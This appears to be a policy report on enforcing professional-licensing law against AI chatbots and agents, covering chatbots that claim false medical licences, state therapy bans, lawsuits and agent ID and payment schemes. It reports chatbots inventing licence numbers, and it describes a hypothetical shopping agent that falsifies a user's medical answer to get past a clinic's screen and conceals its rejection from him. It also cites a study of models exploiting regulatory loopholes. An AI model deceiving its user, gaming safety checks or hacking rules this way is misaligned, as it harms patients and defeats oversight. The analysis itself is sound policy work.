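The test was small, and some of its prompts were leading. Replika's chatbot first said that it couldn't give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It gave a licence number only after the reporter told the chatbot it was a doctor. Someone who has written such an instruction is unlikely to believe the answer, but a stranger who finds Dr. Jenna through a search might. The test also did not measure how often each chatbot made the claim or whether ordinary users were fooled.

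Kindroid told White that when a user asks a character playing a physician for a licence number, the model invents one to suit the role, just as it might invent a patient's history, and that it has no access to the state's register. This explanation is plausible, but it does not excuse the error. The results from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini suggest that a company can prevent such answers, at least in a simple test.

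Suing one provider at a time evidently did not end the problem across the market, at least within a month. The suit against Character.AI may have had some effect, since Replika said it had "taken measures" over "valid concerns" in the suit. But Replika's chatbot still gave a false number, and three of the five companies did not answer Spotlight PA's questions about safeguards.

Enforcement is also slow compared with the few minutes a user needs to create a new chatbot that poses as a doctor. In June 2025 a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America filed a complaint with the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of every state, accusing Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio of letting "therapy bots" falsely claim licences (Consumer Federation of America, 2025). Pennsylvania set up a 12-member task force and a public reporting line in February 2026 and sued in May, eleven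 months after the complaint.

These sites are easier to find than the illegal pharmacies that changed domains every week, and they have known owners. But some owners are much further away. Talkie belongs to MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, so an order from a court in Harrisburg might have no effect unless an app store acted on it. Before suing anyone else, a state could at least run Spotlight PA's questions on a hundred sites every month and publish the results, which would cost very little.

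### State bans on AI therapy

Some legislatures have instead written rules for the whole market. According to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026), Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont had banned these chatbots by November 2026. The laws it calls bans are quite different from one another, as three of them show.

| State | What the law forbids | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty per violation |
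|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada (July 2025) | Offering AI that is programmed to do a mental health professional's work, or presenting it as able to | Division of Public and Behavioral Health | $15,000 |
| Illinois (August 2025) | Offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation | $10,000 |
| Tennessee (July 2026) | Advertising or presenting AI as a qualified mental health professional | Attorney general, under consumer protection law | $5,000 |

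Illinois also restricts how human therapists use AI. They may use it for scheduling, billing and notes, but they cannot let it talk to clients as a therapist or make treatment decisions on its own. Tennessee's law is much narrower and allows a chatbot to discuss a user's depression if nobody presents the chatbot as a professional.

Other states have concentrated on titles. Delaware forbids any "nonhuman entity" to use titles such as "doctor" or "registered nurse", and bars it from getting a licence or practising medicine, as Cooley reports. Since January 2026, California's licensing boards have been able to act against AI companies whose products falsely imply that a licensed person is giving the care. Emilie would plainly break rules like these, and a regulator could prove it from a screenshot.

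Deciding what counts as therapy is much harder. Illinois defines it as a service to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health, but exempts self-help materials, peer support and religious counselling. An app that teaches breathing exercises is probably self-help, while an app that discusses a user's childhood every evening for three months looks more like therapy. A general assistant can do both in one conversation, even if no one marketed it for either.

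The penalties are small for a large company, unless a state counts every conversation as a separate violation. They could easily ruin a start-up.

### Ash leaves Illinois

Slingshot AI built its app Ash specifically for mental health support. After the Illinois law took effect, Slingshot stopped serving people there. Users in Illinois who downloaded Ash saw a message urging them to write to their legislators. The message blamed "misguided legislation" for banning Ash while leaving general chatbots free to cause harm, the Associated Press reported in September 2025.

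Slingshot's argument serves its own interests, but it is partly right. The laws most affect companies that openly say they offer therapy. ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not market as a therapist, stayed available in Illinois. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A ban on specialised apps does not cover most of those conversations.

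Other companies changed how they described their products. Earkick, for example, changed its chatbot's description from "AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". This may satisfy a law like Tennessee's, which covers how a company presents its product. It should not satisfy Illinois's law if the chatbot still does the same work, but an official would have to read the conversations to find out.

Slingshot's decision to block Illinois differs from the half-hearted geoblocks at BitMEX and Binance. Illinois has about 4% of the American population, so Slingshot gave up relatively little by leaving, while openly breaking the law could have alarmed its investors. A company in that position will often comply before anyone fines it. Neither Illinois nor Nevada appears to have announced a fine under its law, so the withdrawal of Ash from Illinois may be the clearest effect of these laws so far.

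Nobody seems to have tracked whether Ash's users in Illinois then turned to general chatbots, found a human therapist or went without help. The best evidence on how people respond when an AI service blocks their location comes from Italy, where OpenAI blocked users for about four weeks in spring 2023 after the data protection authority objected to how ChatGPT handled personal data. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that the output of Italian software developers fell by around half in the first two business days and then recovered. Searches for VPNs and use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose at the same time.

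Programmers are unusually good at getting round a block, and they had work to finish. Someone who wants to talk about a bad week may not bother with a VPN when another chatbot is easy to open. For the therapy bans, users switching to other chatbots is therefore probably a bigger problem than users getting round the block. Blocking one American state is also less precise than blocking a country, since internet addresses near a border can be matched to the wrong state and phones often connect through a network hub elsewhere.

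Utah has chosen to supervise such chatbots rather than ban them, and has a waiver agreement with the mental health app ElizaChat. States are currently guessing which approach protects people better, which depends largely on what those people would use otherwise.

### Patients who sue OpenAI

Private lawsuits can target general chatbots, which the therapy bans mostly don't cover. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. He alleges that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence and discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is not meant to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

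In a similar suit, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A third suit accuses OpenAI of breaking California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, 2026).

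Winters and the parents both sued in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, so they have little of the usual trouble collecting damages from a distant provider. They would have that trouble if the same advice had come from an anonymous operator running an open-weight model abroad.

The licensing claim may help Winters less than it seems to. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient said that a chiropractor without a medical licence had paralysed her. New York's highest court held that the missing licence did not by itself prove negligence, because any injury would have come from poor treatment rather than from the lack of a licence. New York later changed that rule by statute, but the causation problem remains. Winters will probably still have to show that the advice was careless and that without it he would have gone to a doctor. The missing licence could help him in other ways, for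 example by undermining any suggestion that ChatGPT was a proper source of treatment advice.

Chatbots give poor advice fairly often, even to careful users. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a doctor at Penn State, told White that common language models gave what doctors considered an accurate diagnosis about 76% of the time in a study she co-authored. She said the error rate is more than double an average doctor's. Newer models may do better, and the comparison with doctors is less fair when the patient would otherwise see no doctor at all, but neither point lessens the injury to a patient harmed by a wrong answer.

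Since October 2025, OpenAI's usage policy has forbidden tailored medical or legal advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is involved. OpenAI said that the model's behaviour had not changed, after some news outlets concluded that ChatGPT would stop answering health questions. The policy mainly covers how customers may use the model. It is a sensible limit on businesses that want to sell AI diagnoses, but it does little for someone who asks ChatGPT about chest pain and gets an answer.

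### Legal advice and the person on the other side

Bad legal advice can also harm someone who never used the chatbot. The American arm of Nippon Life, a Japanese insurer, sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago in March 2026. Nippon had settled a disability claim with Graciela Dela Torre in 2024. By its account, she later uploaded an email from her lawyer to ChatGPT, came to distrust the lawyer, and used ChatGPT to try to reopen the case. She filed dozens of documents, at least one of which cited a case that did not exist.

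Nippon accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, abusing the court process and interfering with the settlement. It wants about $300,000 for its costs and $10 million in punitive damages. OpenAI says the complaint has no merit.

Disclaimers are a poor defence here, because Nippon never agreed to OpenAI's terms or read its warnings. A licensed lawyer who cited invented cases in a filing would face a fine or suspension, so most lawyers check their citations. A court can punish Dela Torre, but she may not have been able to tell that the citation was false.

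OpenAI has good arguments too. Dela Torre chose to file the papers, and people without lawyers have long filed hopeless motions. Judges can dismiss those motions and limit further ones. If a company were liable to the opposing party for helping someone write a motion, chatbots might refuse to help the many people who have a sound case but cannot afford a lawyer.

In 1999 a federal judge in Texas held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that filled in wills and contracts from a user's answers, was practising law without a licence. Within months the Texas legislature changed the law to allow such software if it clearly stated that it was no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court then set aside the ruling. Legislators may react in the same way if a court bans a chatbot that millions of voters find useful.

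Federal regulators have found it easier to attack false advertising. In a settlement that became final in 2025, the Federal Trade Commission made DoNotPay, which sold what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", pay $193,000 and stop claiming without evidence that it could match a human lawyer. The commission did not have to decide whether software can practise law, and its order applies to customers in all 50 states.

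### A licensed AI law firm in England

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority for England and Wales announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that delivers its service through AI. Garfield helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. Its software can write a polite reminder for £2, then a formal demand, then the documents for the small claims court.

Under the regulator's limits, the software must get the client's approval before each step and does not suggest case law, which language models are especially likely to invent. Philip Young, the solicitor who co-founded the firm, planned to check every output at first and only samples later.

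Garfield itself holds the authorisation, must carry the same minimum insurance as other firms, and has named solicitors who answer for what the system produces. If it sends a false claim to court, the client can complain about the company and the regulator can suspend its authorisation. It makes no difference to the client who developed the underlying model or where it runs. Regulators had much weaker options against Done, because medical boards could discipline its clinicians but the company had no medical licence to lose.

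Checking only a sample of letters saves the solicitors most of their time, which lets the firm charge £2, but they will never see most letters. Leaving the rest unchecked seems acceptable for a standard demand over an unpaid invoice. It would be harder to accept for an eviction or an asylum claim, where the client could lose far more than £10,000 and a later correction might come too late.

Garfield's model also depends on English law, which, unlike the law in most American states, reserves only a few legal activities for authorised people and lets anyone give general legal advice. Garfield needs its licence because it handles claims in court, and conducting litigation is a reserved activity. An unlicensed chatbot based in California can lawfully advise the same English business on recovering its money and draft the letter for free, with no insurance and no solicitor accountable for mistakes.

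## Enforcing rules on AI agents that act across borders

The chatbots that Pennsylvania and Spotlight PA tested could only hold conversations. An AI agent can also fill in a clinic's form, pay and have the drugs posted. It may work for the clinic, as in the earlier Alaska example, or for the patient, which is a newer problem for regulators. Offshore casinos and pharmacies had to attract customers, whereas a customer's agent can search worldwide for a provider.

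### An agent that picks the easiest clinic

Suppose a man in Ohio wants semaglutide, a prescription drug for diabetes and weight loss. He uses an AI agent on his phone, operated by a large American company, and tells it to get the drug cheaply and without much fuss. The agent finds three services.

| Service | What it asks for | Price per month |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic whose doctors hold Ohio licences | Video visit and a blood test | $249 |
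| Clinic in Florida whose doctors hold only Florida licences | Questionnaire and a photograph | $199 |
| Foreign website with its own doctor and pharmacy | Questionnaire | $89 |

The agent picks the foreign website. The questionnaire requires a body mass index of at least 30, and the man's is 26, so he is rejected. The agent goes back, enters 30 and gets the prescription. It pays with his card, and the drug arrives ten days later. He never finds out that he was first rejected or that the doctor was abroad.

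The foreign doctor has treated a patient in Ohio without an Ohio licence, and the pharmacy has sent a prescription drug to an American consumer, which federal law almost always forbids. Ohio can do little about either. The patient has taken part in an illegal import, but authorities rarely pursue people who buy small amounts for themselves.

The legal position of the company that operates the agent is less clear. Comparing clinics and filling in a form is closer to what a search engine or a helpful relative does than to practising medicine. The company would be at more risk if it knew that its agents regularly bought from illegal pharmacies and let the agents continue, since Google paid $500 million because it had that kind of knowledge.

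The false answer is the hardest part of the case. A human assistant who entered 30 would have lied to get a prescription. But the man did not know about the false answer, the company's staff never saw the form, and the agent is not a legal person. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that concepts such as intent do not transfer easily from people to AI systems. Unless a court finds the man or the company careless, there may be no one to hold legally responsible for the false answer.

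If the agent had picked the Florida clinic, Ohio could at least have complained to Florida's medical board. The agent chose a more distant provider because it had to avoid fuss such as a video visit and a blood test. Nobody in this example wanted to evade a licensing law, but an agent that treats safety checks as obstacles will tend to find the provider that requires the fewest.

### What an agent changes for regulators

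**Finding the provider.** Investigators have often found illegal pharmacies through the same spam and search results that customers see. A clinic that gets its customers through AI agents needs no advertising and hardly needs a website that people can read, so it would be harder to find this way. But regulators could use their own agents to make test purchases, with much less work than it took the researchers who spent years making them.

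**Determining where the service happens.** When a patient in Ohio uses an AI agent to reach an online clinic, the care takes place in Ohio, because the patient is there. But if the agent runs in a data centre in Virginia, the clinic sees a Virginian internet address, so it can't reliably block patients in Ohio even if it tries to. It would have to ask where the patient is and trust the answer. The clinic could also argue that it never sought customers in Ohio, which would be true more often with agents. The EU's cryptocurrency rules accept this kind of argument from foreign exchanges.

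When a doctor refuses a patient, the patient has to find time to try another. An AI agent can approach twenty clinics in an afternoon, or adjust its answers until a clinic accepts them. State prescription databases do not record refusals, so a doctor would not know that others had already refused.

**Hosting and blocking.** When a site is blocked, an agent may look for its new address, which would make casual customers as persistent as determined ones. The security scholar Brian Nussbaum predicted in *Offshore* (2023) that AI companies would copy offshore finance. He imagined a Bermudan holding company that licensed a model from Ireland, ran it in Brazil and sent the profits to Guernsey.

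An app store can remove a clinic's app, but the man's agent didn't need one. The store could remove the agent instead, though millions of users would then lose it because of one bad clinic.

The company that operates the man's agent is a new intermediary, and probably the most useful one for enforcement. It has offices, revenue and a reputation in the United States, and it could stop all its agents from ordering drugs from unlicensed pharmacies by checking each seller against a list. The model's developer could train the model to refuse such orders, or close the account of an operator that ignores the problem. Neither company has much reason to act until a regulator asks, because customers who get cheap semaglutide are usually satisfied.

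### Identifiers for agents

If the man became ill, Ohio's investigators would want to know which agent filled in the form and who is responsible for it. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed an ID for each instance of an AI system, roughly one user's session with it. They chose this unit because the same model can behave very differently in two users' sessions, for instance if an attacker has hijacked one of the sessions.

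In their basic version, the identifier has one part for the system and another for the instance. It links to a description of the system and its tests, a record of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or that the instance created. The links between agents matter when one delegates work. In one of their scenarios, a user's agent starts several others, perhaps through different companies, to make scam calls. The police trace one call to one agent, then follow the links back to the original agent and its user.

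An ID is useful only if the recipient can trust it. Ordinary web encryption prevents anyone from altering an ID on the way, and digital signatures prevent anyone from forging one in a company's name. To prevent someone from attaching a genuine ID to a different agent, the company would have to tie the ID cryptographically to what the agent sends. Even then, the information in the ID could be wrong. For example, Chan and colleagues noted that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the system's published description.

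*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper, describes "identity binding", which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. The paper compares this to a car's number plate. A trusted intermediary could hold the user's name and release it for a legal claim, so the clinic would not have to see it. The paper also proposes separate channels for agents, so that a service could block a misbehaving agent without blocking people, and ways to undo what an agent has done.

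Agents could carry certificates too, for example about how they handle private data or how closely a person supervises them. But certificates can mislead. TRUSTe often certified websites' privacy policies without checking them. Bad sites had more to gain from looking respectable, and Chan and colleagues cite evidence that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

For cross-border licensing, an ID would need to show where the client is and whether anyone involved holds a licence there, which the examples in these papers leave out. With a verified location, the Florida clinic could no longer claim not to know that its patient was in Ohio. The foreign website would not ask for an ID, so a requirement to check IDs has to fall on businesses that want to stay legal, such as card issuers and domestic pharmacies.

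IDs also create risks for honest users. Advertisers could follow an agent from site to site, and governments could demand the names behind it. The 2024 paper recommends only limited experiments, mainly where agents move large sums or contact people. Under its proposal, agents without an ID could still use services, perhaps at a slower rate. That seems right for ordinary browsing, but the case for a firm requirement is stronger for prescriptions and court filings, since patients and litigants already have to give their names.

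### What Visa, Mastercard and Google tell the merchant

The payment industry has gone furthest in building something like these IDs, because merchants need to tell a customer's agent from a fraudster's bot.

Under its Trusted Agent Protocol, Visa vets each agent and gives it a signing key, according to VentureBeat. The agent signs its requests to a merchant's website, and the merchant checks the signature with the agent's public key (Visa, *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*). Mastercard also registers agents before letting them pay, and issues them "agentic tokens", which replace the card number and mark the payment as an agent's (Fourez, 2025, *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*).

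| System | About the agent | About the customer | About the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | Signature showing that Visa approved it | Whether the merchant knows the customer, an identity token, and optional device or location data | Whether the agent wants to browse or buy, and optional payment details |
| Mastercard | Signature showing that Mastercard registered it | Identity token | Basket, spending limits, period of validity and payment token |
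| Google | Signature from the agent's key, if it buys unsupervised | The customer's signed permission, limited to the relevant parts | Proof that the agent may buy this exact basket |

The Visa row draws on Help Net Security's *Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* and on Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants that covers both networks. The guide also forbids agents to use cards a customer has saved with a shop, because the customer's bank could not tell that an agent was paying.

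Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) relies on signed permissions called mandates. Under its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the man's order would proceed roughly as follows if the agent bought the drug without asking him again.

1. He approves limits on a secure screen that no language model controls, such as "semaglutide, up to $100, this week". His signature covers the limits and the agent's public key.
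2. The pharmacy sends the agent a signed checkout that lists the item and the price.
3. The agent signs two mandates, one for the checkout and one for the payment. Each contains a digital fingerprint of the pharmacy's checkout, so neither works for a different order.
4. The company that holds his card details compares the payment mandate with his limits and releases a payment credential.
5. The pharmacy compares the checkout mandate with the limits, and its payment processor confirms that the credential belongs to this order.
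6. Both sides receive signed receipts, which they can use as evidence in a dispute.

This could help stop illegal pharmacies from disguising drug payments as cosmetics or groceries, as they have in the past. The pharmacy would have to sign a description of what it sold, and the agent would keep a copy. But the payment mandate refers to the basket by its digital fingerprint, so the bank does not necessarily see what the man bought. The specification leaves open how anyone would retrieve the checkout mandate during a dispute.

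Mastercard and Google have added a record called Verifiable Intent, which links the customer's identity, the instructions and the resulting purchase. Each party sees only the part it needs, according to *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026). In the semaglutide case, the record could show that the man asked for a cheap supply and never asked anyone to lie, but it might not include the answers on the medical form.

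All these systems mainly protect honest merchants from bad agents, but Ohio's problem is an approved agent that buys from a bad merchant. Signature checks don't prevent this, because an illegal pharmacy can perform them too. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limits, so someone could write one that allows drug purchases only from pharmacies licensed in the customer's state. The limit would have to go in the payment mandate, which the card company checks, rather than the checkout mandate, where the pharmacy would be checking its own licence.

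### What is in use in December 2026

Agent payments are still rare. Visa had nearly 50 AI partners live in October 2026 and expected to double that number within months, according to *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026). Visa's chief executive said that agent payments would remain "very small" through the next financial year. In July, Mastercard cited an estimate that agents handle 0.4% of online purchases worldwide and 0.2% of their value.

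The standards are also new. Verifiable Intent was at version 0.1 when Mastercard wrote its guide. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for payment cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for agents. Visa said in November that it would extend its European preparation programme from banks to merchants and payment companies, as IT Finanzmagazin's *Visa erweitert Agentic-Ready-Programm auf Acquirer und Zahlungsdienstleister* (2026) reported.

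No general system of agent IDs appears to be in use outside payments. Andrew Shikiar runs the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes authentication standards. In September, in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he described the question of who is behind an agent's transaction as unresolved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that the tools for detecting and correcting agents' harmful behaviour are even less mature. A regulator who wanted to trace the man's order today would therefore start with the card payment and the operator's logs.

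### Agents that refuse to break the law

One legal proposal would put the duty to obey the law on the agent itself. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions even when their users would benefit. They reason from the law on human agents, such as employees and brokers. An employee who commits fraud on the boss's orders is still guilty, and the law relies on that to stop bosses from getting crimes done through other people. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a separate analysis, summarises this argument. If software has no such duty, an employer can use a program to do what a clerk might refuse to do.

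A law-following agent would have entered 26 on the form and stopped when the website refused. It should also have rejected the foreign pharmacy, if it could tell that the sale was illegal. This would work without Ohio having to reach anyone abroad, which is the proposal's main attraction for cross-border cases.

The agent would still need to know whose law to follow. Texas and New York, for example, have opposing laws on sending abortion pills by post. If agents follow the law where the user is, they will respect licensing rules but also help enforce every local ban, including those of repressive governments. If they follow the law where the provider is, they will help users get round both the licensing rules and the bans. The developer has to choose, perhaps differently for different laws, and many users will never know that it made a choice.

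An agent could also obey the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether training encourages this. Their benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated sets of rules, 32 of which reconstruct real regulations as they stood before authorities closed known loopholes. The researchers rewarded a language model for plans that scored well under the rules, without asking it to look for loopholes. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, they banned that plan and continued training.

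The model rediscovered about 61% of the loopholes that authorities had closed in real life. It seldom refused when asked to maximise a score, although models often refused when the researchers asked for loopholes directly. When shown its own plans, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitable. Heavier penalties mostly delayed the discoveries, and some later plans used the wording of a new ban but kept the mechanism it prohibited.

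Training may matter less than the headline result suggests. Without any training, the same model found about 54% of the real loopholes when the researchers sampled many answers. In one group of fictional rule systems, sampling did better than training on those systems, by 61% to 52%. The real loopholes were also public knowledge, so some could have been in the model's pretraining data. The rewards favoured plans that beat the previous best, which pushed the model to keep searching. The study was also a simulation, in which open-weight models wrote plans but did not carry them out.

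The experiment is still a reason to worry about the man's instruction. He asked for nothing illegal by saying "cheaply and without much fuss", so a filter that looks for bad requests would let the instruction through. Liu and colleagues conclude that developers need to monitor outcomes as well as prompts. For a shopping agent, that could mean checking which pharmacies it orders from and how often it changes an answer after a refusal.

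### Licensing the operator and a compact for AI services

Licensing the operator would give regulators a company they could suspend, as England's regulator could suspend Garfield.Law. This would suit a clinic whose AI prescribes. It would fit the man's general shopping agent poorly, because the operator of an agent that both books flights and orders semaglutide would need a licence for every regulated trade the agent might deal with. A narrower rule would be easier to apply, such as requiring agents to order prescription drugs only from licensed pharmacies.

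A company that needed 50 state licences for its AI clinic would face the same problem as a doctor who treats patients in every state. States could agree on a compact for AI services, as they have for doctors and nurses, though none appears to exist yet. Under such a compact, one state would examine the system, and the others would accept the results and share reports of harm.

An AI compact would need different entry requirements from those for doctors. It would have to approve a particular version of a system, test it on cases the developer had not seen, and decide which updates need a new test. A developer may change its model several times a year, so annual approval could be out of date within weeks.

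Discipline would also have much larger effects. Suspending a doctor affects perhaps a few thousand patients, but suspending an AI system in every member state could leave a million people without their prescriptions. Regulators might hesitate to suspend one, and a compact would need a plan to move its patients to other providers. The company could also choose the most lenient state for its examination. Each state should therefore probably issue its own licence and keep the power to withdraw it, as in the doctors' compact. Under the nurses' model, every state would rely on a single examination that nobody yet has much experience in running.

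### The EU AI Act and foreign companies

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act covers any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is. It also covers foreign developers and operators if people use the system's output in the EU. A clinic in Serbia that lets an AI system choose treatment for a patient in Vienna would fall under the Act even if the system ran only in Belgrade.

The Act's preamble says this second rule is meant to prevent circumvention, and refers to output that a company intends for use in the EU. Agents make that intention harder to prove. If the patient's agent found the Serbian clinic by itself, the clinic could say it never wanted Austrian customers. Regular deliveries to Austria would weaken that excuse, but a clinic that sends only a digital prescription leaves less evidence.

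Foreign developers of high-risk systems must appoint a representative in the EU whom authorities can contact. Most breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. These rules should work well on companies that want to keep their European customers. But a clinic that ignores Austrian medical licensing probably won't appoint a representative either, and Austria would have as much trouble collecting a fine from it as players have had collecting money from casinos in Malta.

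An amendment to the Act postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act also does not replace national licences, so an AI system that met all of the Act's requirements could still break Austrian law by practising medicine.

### Federal pre-emption in the United States

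Congress could reduce the differences between American states by overriding (pre-empting) their AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump directed the Justice Department, by executive order, to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so the laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

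Congress had apparently passed no general override of state laws by early December 2026, though proposals continued. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would override some of these laws. The company said it would rewrite the wording, which was "not precise enough", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

The effect of a federal override of state AI laws on regulated services would depend heavily on its wording. Illinois's ban on AI therapy is plainly an AI law. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act doesn't mention AI, but the state has used it against Character.AI's chatbots. If the override covered only laws written specifically for AI, companies would still face 50 versions of the older licensing laws. If it also covered licensing laws as applied to AI, it could exempt software from rules that bind every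 human doctor.

Supporters of pre-emption are right that a single national rule would end arbitrage between states, but whether patients benefit depends on what the rule requires. If Congress removed the state laws without replacing them, arbitrage would end only because every state would be equally lenient.

### Models that people run themselves

Most of these measures depend on a company that operates the agent. If someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, regulators have no company to suspend and the developer has no account to close. The user can remove the model's refusals, give it no ID and tell it to enter whatever answers a clinic's form requires. The AI Act largely does not apply to this user, since it exempts purely personal use from an operator's duties.

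Open-weight models are good enough for this. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026. The best American one was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Even a two-year gap would hardly matter for ordering semaglutide, which mostly involves reading websites and filling in forms. The largest open models need hardware that few people own, so many users would rent it from a hosting company that a regulator could reach, but smaller models run on a good laptop.

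Chan and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their proposal for IDs. They suggest a free service that would issue IDs to people who run their own agents, like the one that gives small websites security certificates. This would help honest users who might otherwise lose access to services, but someone who wanted to stay anonymous would not sign up.

But a private model still needs a pharmacy to supply semaglutide, and a legitimate pharmacy needs a prescription from a prescriber whose licence it can check. If the man forges a prescription, he commits a crime, and Ohio can easily find him at the delivery address. A lawsuit written by a model still needs a court to accept it, and the judge can fine the person who filed it. A model that gambles or trades needs an account at a bank, casino or exchange, and most of these have to verify their customers' identities. These businesses can apply the same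 checks to everyone and hold the customer responsible without knowing which model the customer used.

Those checks have gaps. An agent using an ordinary web browser can pass for a person, and, as Chan and colleagues note, tests that distinguish people from software have become unreliable. Mastercard's ban on using saved cards therefore stops only agents that identify themselves. A customer who pays an illegal pharmacy in cryptocurrency avoids the card networks, and the parcel may still get through customs.

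Licensing law is usually aimed at people who offer services to others, not at someone who uses a private model only for themselves. Anyone who sells an AI doctor to the public has to attract customers and collect their money, even if the model is free to download, so regulators can look for that business in the usual ways. An anonymous volunteer who gives the service away would be harder to stop.

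Licensing rules are hardest to enforce on services that consist entirely of advice. Someone who wants a diagnosis, a legal opinion or a conversation about depression needs nothing from a pharmacy, court or bank, and a model running on their laptop can provide it without anyone else knowing. Licensing rules cannot realistically prevent this, but a state could make reliable advice easier to get so that fewer people depend on untested models.
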